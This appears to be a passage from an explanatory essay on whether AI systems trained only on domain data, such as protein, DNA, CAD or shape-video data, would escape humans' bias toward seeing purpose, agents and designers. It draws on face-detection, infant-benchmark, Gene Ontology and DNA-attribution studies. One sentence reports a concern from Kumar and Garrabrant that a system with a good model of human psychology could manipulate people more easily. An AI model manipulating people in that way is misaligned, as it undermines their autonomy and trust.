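LLaVA responded to the illusory faces only with some wordings. When the options were just the category names, it answered "human" for 11% of the illusory faces and 17% of the backgrounds. When the prompt mentioned that the image might contain a face-like pattern, it answered "human" for 96% of the illusory faces and 99.5% of the backgrounds. The CLIP models were just as sensitive to the wording of the option "other". When that option was described concretely, for example as "household objects without a face", neither CLIP model called any plain patch human, and both chose "human" more often for illusory faces than for backgrounds.

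The results also don't consistently differ between models trained with and without text. SmolVLM learned from both images and text, yet it called illusory faces human about as rarely as ViT did. ViT's low rate is also hard to interpret. ViT can't read a question, so Chen and colleagues averaged its internal activity over the illusory faces in each category and assigned every new image to the category with the closest average. They tested categories defined this way on photographs of real people in four of the other models, and three called at least 93% of the photographs human, but they didn't test ViT. It may have called few illusory faces human only because the method was poor at finding human faces of any kind.

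RetinaFace gives clearer evidence about networks trained without text. In Chen and colleagues' test, it reported only 51 of 4,522 illusory faces (1.1%) as faces, but its errors followed human judgments. The rate was 2.5% for illusory faces that people had read as human and 0.7% for the others, and it was higher for faces that people found easy to spot than for hard ones. A detector can therefore make this error much less often than people do, but on similar images. The lower rate could mean that the detector has less of the bias, or only that it has a higher threshold for reporting a face.

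Exposure to text doesn't guarantee pareidolia either. CLIP was trained on captions for an enormous number of photographs, but when Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) gave it 250 pieces of cloud in *Diamonds in the Sky*, it found no animals in any of them. Neither did OneFormer, an object detector. In one cloud, though, 60% of the people surveyed saw the sheep and the horse that the paper's own method had predicted.

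### Human choices in photographs

None of these experiments measures over-attribution of purpose. RetinaFace outputs a box and a confidence score, which cannot represent any intention behind a face or who put it there. In people, too, seeing a face is distinct from attributing a mind, since someone who sees a face in an electrical socket doesn't usually think the socket has a mind.

Hamilton and colleagues' annotators marked each face and recorded whether it looked accidental or designed. They judged only 47% to be accidental. Many of the others may have been made to look like faces, in which case seeing a face is not a mistake and inferring a designer is correct. An experiment on designer inference could use these labels, but it couldn't test a detector that only draws boxes around faces.

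Human choices also shape the photographs. People decide what to photograph and what to put in the centre, and they are very interested in faces. Gupta and Dobs note that many of the object images contain faces, even though "face" was not one of the object categories. People also chose the categories, although a network of this kind receives them as arbitrary numbers, without the words' meanings. Hamilton and colleagues used CLIP to find their images, so the collection may favour objects that a model trained on captions already associates with faces.

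### Goals in videos of shapes

Videos of moving shapes come closer to agency. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned psychologists' experiments with infants into simple animations, seen from above, in which a shape moves around a grid towards objects. They trained networks on 28,000 sets of these videos and nothing else, then tested them on new situations.

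Each test begins with eight short videos that establish how a shape behaves. The network is then given two endings, one plausible and one not, and its prediction error serves as a measure of surprise. It passes if the error is higher for the implausible ending, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The most important test uses the same swap as the videos of the girl and the cake. After a shape has repeatedly gone to one of two objects, the objects change places, and the shape should go to the same object in its new place.

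Two of the networks predicted the shape's next move, one of them with a recurrent memory that processes the earlier videos in order. A third, also with such a memory, predicted the next frame of the video. These are some of their scores:

| What the network should expect | Next move, no recurrent memory | Next move, recurrent memory | Next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape follows its preferred object | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
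| A preference belongs to one shape only | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| The shape takes an efficient path | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Only a previously efficient shape will be efficient | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| The shape fetches a key when a barrier blocks its way | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

None of the networks learned that a shape can want a particular object. The two with recurrent memories scored at chance, and in about 70% of trials they predicted that the shape would go to the closer object. The third scored well below chance because it predicted that the shape would return to the place it had gone before. By contrast, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11-month-old infants given the benchmark expected actions to be directed towards objects.

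The networks did predict efficient movement, and the two with recurrent memories made an error that looks like over-attribution. Infants who have watched a shape take pointless detours form no expectation about its next path, but these two networks predicted that it would move efficiently. They need not have attributed a goal to it, since even a dropped stone takes a short path to the ground. None of the four kinds of training video shows a shape taking detours, so the networks may simply have learned that shapes take short paths.

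Hein and Diepold report in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* that a video transformer, a newer type of network, matched infants' expectations on the benchmark more closely than earlier networks had, though they add a caution based on its errors. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead describes a program with an explicit model of agents' minds. Its designers built in the idea of a goal, so the program can't show where that idea comes from.

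Performance also depends on how much the test differs from the training. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built a similar benchmark, AGENT, from three-dimensional animations. Its training and test videos differ less than those in the benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that networks that predict moves did better on AGENT. A network that passes only when the test resembles its training may have learned how particular videos continue rather than anything about goals.

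Some recent models trained on both images and text predict as often as people do that a girl will follow a cake to its new place. Text might have helped them learn about goals, but they are also far larger than Gandhi and colleagues' networks and were trained on many more kinds of image. Humans don't need text for the tendency to begin, since babies a few days old already turn towards simple shapes that move as if alive (*When shapes are more than shapes*).

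The benchmark can't measure how often a network wrongly attributes goals, because all its moving shapes are meant to be agents, even the inefficient ones. It includes nothing like a ball that a pendulum knocks towards an object, or a triangle that merely drifts. A successor, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, also tests whether networks can identify agents. The informative measure of over-attribution would be how often a network trained only on such videos expects a lifeless shape to pursue an object.

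## Whether training only on domain data would remove the biases

Face detectors that have never read a word still report faces in some objects. This is awkward for an argument that otherwise sounds convincing:

1. Models get their tendency to see purpose, intention and design from human text.
2. A domain-only system trains on no general human text.
3. Therefore a domain-only system lacks the tendency.

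We can conclude that training only on domain data would remove the tendency to see purpose, intention and design only if text is the sole source of that tendency. If it has another source, a system could have it without being trained on any text.

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 forum post by the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the related but more cautious claim that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. They are concerned with safety, since a system with a good model of human psychology could manipulate people more easily, and they don't discuss over-attribution.

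### A network with no word for purpose

The argument is strongest for a network trained only on protein sequences, which are strings of letters standing for amino acids. Its data contain no phrases such as "so that", no creation stories, no ratings from people who like explanations that cite a purpose, and no psychologists' reports of the bias, so the network can't learn the bias from human writing or judgments.

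But a network that only fills in missing amino acids can't accept a purpose for a rock, and neither can a network that only sorts photographs. The argument becomes interesting when the system could make the mistake, for example when it labels what a protein does, predicts where a shape will go, or estimates the probability that somebody made an object. People usually have to supply labels or examples for such tasks, and these can contain ideas about purpose.

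The premise that biases come from text is also open to dispute. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models do more than mirror their training data. For example, they prefer text by language models to text by people, and this preference is hard to trace to anything in the data. Training on text might still produce it indirectly, if models favour passages they can easily predict. The paper also points out that many biases seem to grow with each generation of models, but this could be because newer models imitate people better. Neither example involves purpose or agency.

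### Functions in biological data

Some protein models are trained on words for function. Biohub's *ESM3* learned to fill in hidden parts of each protein's sequence, structure and function labels. A user can give it a function keyword and ask for a new protein to match. ESM3 improves by scoring its own output, without human raters, so it meets one condition of the strong argument but not another, that the data contain no words for purpose.

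Biologists record what genes do in a shared database, the Gene Ontology, which AI developers have used as training data. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) counts more than 1.1 million annotations backed by experiments, taken from over 185,000 papers. It defines a biological process as all the steps needed to achieve a "specific biological objective". The categories are therefore defined in the language of purpose, even if a network receives them only as code numbers.

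Labels that describe biological functions aren't wrong for doing so. According to the encyclopedia article *Teleological Notions in Biology*, most scholars think modern biology can't do without notions of function and purpose. *The Gene Ontology and the Meaning of Biological Function* (Thomas, 2017) explains the two main ways to define a function. The first defines a thing's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping is likely to be its function. The second defines a function as whatever a part contributes to a larger system, regardless of how the part arose. The Gene Ontology is meant to describe functions in the first sense, and a network trained on correct labels of this kind would learn purposes that the evidence supports.

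Some labels, however, imply more than the evidence shows. Two proteins may stick together in an experiment without benefiting the organism, and Thomas describes a long debate within the consortium about its "protein binding" label. (The 1.1 million annotations exclude direct uses of that label.) A bigger dispute concerns ENCODE, a project that catalogued biochemical activity across the human genome and announced that it had found functions for much of the genome. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, object that every structure in the genome has effects but only some have functions, so biologists shouldn't assume a function without evidence.

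If a developer trained a network on a catalogue that called every activity a function, the network would probably over-attribute function to DNA. Training only on domain data therefore might not remove the bias, because data without prose can still contain human mistakes in judgment. Thomas, however, thinks most Gene Ontology labels refer to functions in the first sense, since most come from small studies of a process that biologists already know matters for survival or reproduction. So the risk depends on which labels the developer uses.

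A network trained on data shaped by function may also fail to learn about function. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (Jiang, Liu and Wang, 2025) tested 12 models trained on DNA. It used engineered stretches of DNA that should make a gene work, then introduced mutations that should disable the gene. Most of the models did not consistently detect the damage. A model that rates broken DNA as highly as working DNA may be unable to tell the two apart, rather than biased toward seeing function where there is none.

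### Parts and puzzles that people made

Engineering data contain traces of purpose in a different form. *Fusion 360 Gallery* (2020) describes a collection made from about 20,000 computer-drawn designs. It records the steps a designer took to build each part, such as sketching a flat outline and then stretching it into a solid. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) argues that a dataset must include these steps to capture what the designer intended, and notes that an older collection of a million shapes keeps only the finished geometry.

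A network that predicts the next design step learns what engineers tend to do, such as cutting four holes near the corners of a plate. It won't learn that the holes are for bolts unless the data include the bolts. But every shape in the training data was designed by someone, so the network has no examples of undesigned shapes. If someone gave it a scan of a pebble, it could only output a sequence of design steps for recreating the pebble.

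Records of chess games are similar, since the players chose their moves in order to win. A network trained to predict those moves may learn to represent something like threats and plans. A network that learns by playing against itself needs no human games, but people still chose the rules and decided what counts as winning. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point about puzzles, which contain some information about their designers even when highly abstract.

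A chess network would be over-attributing purpose if it represented a plan where there was no player, such as behind moves made by a random program, but not if it did so for a player's moves. This could be tested by comparing how strongly its internal activity indicates a plan in real games and in random ones.

### When false alarms are the best policy

Training can also make false alarms common when the data contain no mistakes about purpose at all. Suppose a system estimates that an agent is present with probability p. If it reports an agent, it risks a false alarm, which costs C_FA. If it stays silent, it risks a miss, which costs C_miss. Reporting has the lower expected cost when

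(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

This is a standard rule of decision theory, and it applies to any system that has to choose between the two errors, even one without language.

As with the rows of coins, the right probability that an agent is present depends on how common agents are. A cue such as a sudden change of direction might be three times as likely when an agent is present as when none is. If half of the cases have agents, the cue raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If only one case in a hundred has an agent, the cue raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of 2.9%.

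A network trained on data where half the cases have agents would therefore overestimate the probability of an agent where agents are rare, putting it at 75% when it should be 2.9%. A dataset built to teach a network about agents is likely to include many of them. For example, in the benchmark of moving shapes based on infant experiments, every shape that moves is an agent.

Even if the network gets the probability right, the system can raise false alarms when misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the system should report an agent whenever the probability exceeds 1/51, or 2.0%. The cue raises the probability to 2.9%, so the system should report one, although 97% of such reports will be false.

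Reporting an agent whenever a cue appears can be sensible even if most of the reports are false alarms, provided that misses are much worse. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases involve an agent, and that a cue appears in 60% of those cases and 20% of the others. The cue then appears in 60 cases with an agent and 1,980 without. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50, reporting an agent in all of these cases gives a total loss of 1,980, while reporting none gives 60 × 50 = 3,000. If a miss counts as only 20, reporting none gives 1,200, so the same system would stop raising false alarms even though its evidence had not changed.

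A system that follows this rule over-reports agents without overestimating how likely they are. Someone can go downstairs to check a noise without thinking it is probably a burglar. An experimenter can distinguish over-reporting from overestimating by asking for a probability as well as a yes or no. A network that answers "yes" and gives a probability of 2.9% has made a reasonable choice, but one that gives 75% where agents are rare has overestimated how likely they are.

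The rule fits some of the human tendencies better than others. Missing a predator or a thief can do serious harm, but failing to see a purpose in a pointy rock rarely harms anyone. This difference might explain why people are quick to suspect agents, but it doesn't explain well why they accept purposes for rocks, unless that is a by-product of thinking about agents, as Kelemen's theory suggests. The calculation shows only that false alarms can arise without text. Whether a particular network produces them depends on its training examples and on how its developers penalise each kind of error.

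### Whether children learn purposes more easily

A learner might also find purposes easier to learn than mechanisms, and could then favour purposes even after hearing just as much about mechanisms. *Young children’s learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations* (Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise, 2018) tested this on 60 children, most of them four or five years old.

The children looked at five drawings of natural things from an invented planet called Bizorm. One group heard a purpose for each, such as that caves there are dark so that animals can hide in them. Another group heard a mechanism, such as that the caves have no holes to let in light. A third group heard only remarks like "Wow, look at this!" The children then explained new drawings of the same kinds of thing, such as another cave, and drawings of five new kinds of thing on Earth, including a river and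 a volcano. The table shows how many purposes and mechanisms each group gave on average, out of five:

| What the children heard | Purposes, same kinds | Mechanisms, same kinds | Purposes, new kinds | Mechanisms, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.40 |
| Purposes | 3.20 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| Mechanisms | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 3.40 |

Some things are easier to explain by a mechanism than by a purpose, so Lombrozo and colleagues used children who had heard no explanations as a baseline. When explaining the same kinds of thing they had heard explained, children who had heard purposes gave 2.9 more purposes than the baseline, and children who had heard mechanisms gave 2.3 more mechanisms. For new kinds of thing, the increases were 0.7 and 1.0. The increases for purposes and mechanisms did not differ significantly in either case, and Lombrozo and colleagues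 conclude that the children learned and generalised both types of explanation equally well. For new kinds of thing, though, only the increase in mechanisms over the baseline was statistically significant.

If learners have no preference of their own, the explanations they come to favour should depend on what they hear, and a model trained on text that mentions purposes less often should show less of the bias. But groups of 20 children are too small to rule out a modest preference. Given how much the children's scores varied, the true difference for the same kinds of thing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 in favour of mechanisms to 1.7 in favour of purposes. Lombrozo and colleagues also urge caution, because a weak early bias could grow into a strong preference as children develop or as people pass beliefs on to each other.

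The children who heard no explanations gave far more mechanisms than purposes for the new kinds of thing, unlike Kelemen's youngest participants. But these children first answered in their own words, whereas Kelemen had offered a choice between a purpose and a mechanism. When Lombrozo and colleagues then offered them that kind of choice, they chose the purpose about half the time. That question came straight after the children's own answers, however, so some may have thought they had been wrong and changed their minds.

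Other evidence suggests that learners contribute some of the bias themselves. Lombrozo and colleagues cite earlier research by Kelemen's group as evidence that children's preference for explanations based on purpose doesn't simply come from what their parents say. When preschoolers asked "why" questions that could have been about either a cause or a purpose, their parents generally answered with a cause. If children favour purposes anyway, the way they learn may be responsible. But children also hear explanations from other sources, and Lombrozo and colleagues mention a picture book that tells its readers the stars shine for them.

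All of these children had heard people talk about purposes for years, so they can't show what a learner trained only on domain data would do. Small networks that have never seen human prose could be used to test this. Researchers could invent a world of coded events in which each event has an earlier cause and a later benefit, both equally easy to predict. They would train some networks to explain events by their causes and others to explain them by their benefits. If the networks needed fewer examples to learn explanations by benefit, or extended those explanations more readily to new events, the preference would have to come from the way they learn.

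### Inferring a designer correctly

A system with none of these biases could still correctly conclude that somebody had designed its world, because people choose the tasks it trains on, often arrange them from easy to hard, and decide what earns a reward. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that plans public transport for a city. This task involves moving people around, so it is hard to specify without revealing something about them.

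Models trained on DNA can already identify the laboratory that designed a sequence. Biologists often insert engineered genes into plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, and share them through a public repository. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) trained a network on 42,364 of these plasmids from 2,230 laboratories, and it identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports on a later competition with 81,833 plasmids. The best team was right 81.9% of the time when choosing among 1,314 categories.

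*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* compares the clues in engineered DNA to those that programmers leave in code. Biologists differ in the parts they choose, their style, their aims and their tools. Nielsen and Voigt found that often no single choice identifies the designer, but a combination of common choices does. Suppose a plasmid has ten independent features, each twice as common in one laboratory's work as in everyone else's. Together they multiply the odds that the plasmid came from that laboratory by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If all 1,314 categories were equally likely at the start, the laboratory's probability rises from less than 0.1% to about 44%.

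People had labelled each training example with its laboratory, so these models didn't arrive at the idea of a designer by themselves. Every plasmid in the competition was engineered, so the results also give no false-alarm rate. The organisers put laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into a category called "Unknown Engineered", but they had no category for natural DNA. The models would therefore have to attribute even a natural plasmid from a soil bacterium to somebody. Low confidence might reveal such cases, but Crook and colleagues found that the confidence of three of the four prizewinning models differed from their accuracy by more than 23 percentage points on average.

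A system that correctly infers a designer and one that is biased towards seeing designers can therefore give the same answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to include cases without a designer and see whether the system's answer changes. For the DNA models, that would mean adding natural plasmids and letting the model answer "nobody". For a system trained in a virtual world, the experimenter could place the doors and keys by hand and let a program scatter the boulders at random. Somebody wrote that program, so the world as a whole has a designer, but nobody chose where any particular boulder went. An unbiased reasoner would attribute a purpose to a key's position but not to a boulder's.

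A system with no concept of agents would never attribute a purpose to a boulder, but it would also miss the purpose of the key. If another player kept moving the key out of reach, the system might learn that keys tend to move away without predicting that the player would hide the next one. It would pass any test that counted only false alarms. In the example with 10,000 cases, it would ignore the cue every time and lose 3,000 units, while a system that raised 1,980 false alarms would lose 1,980.
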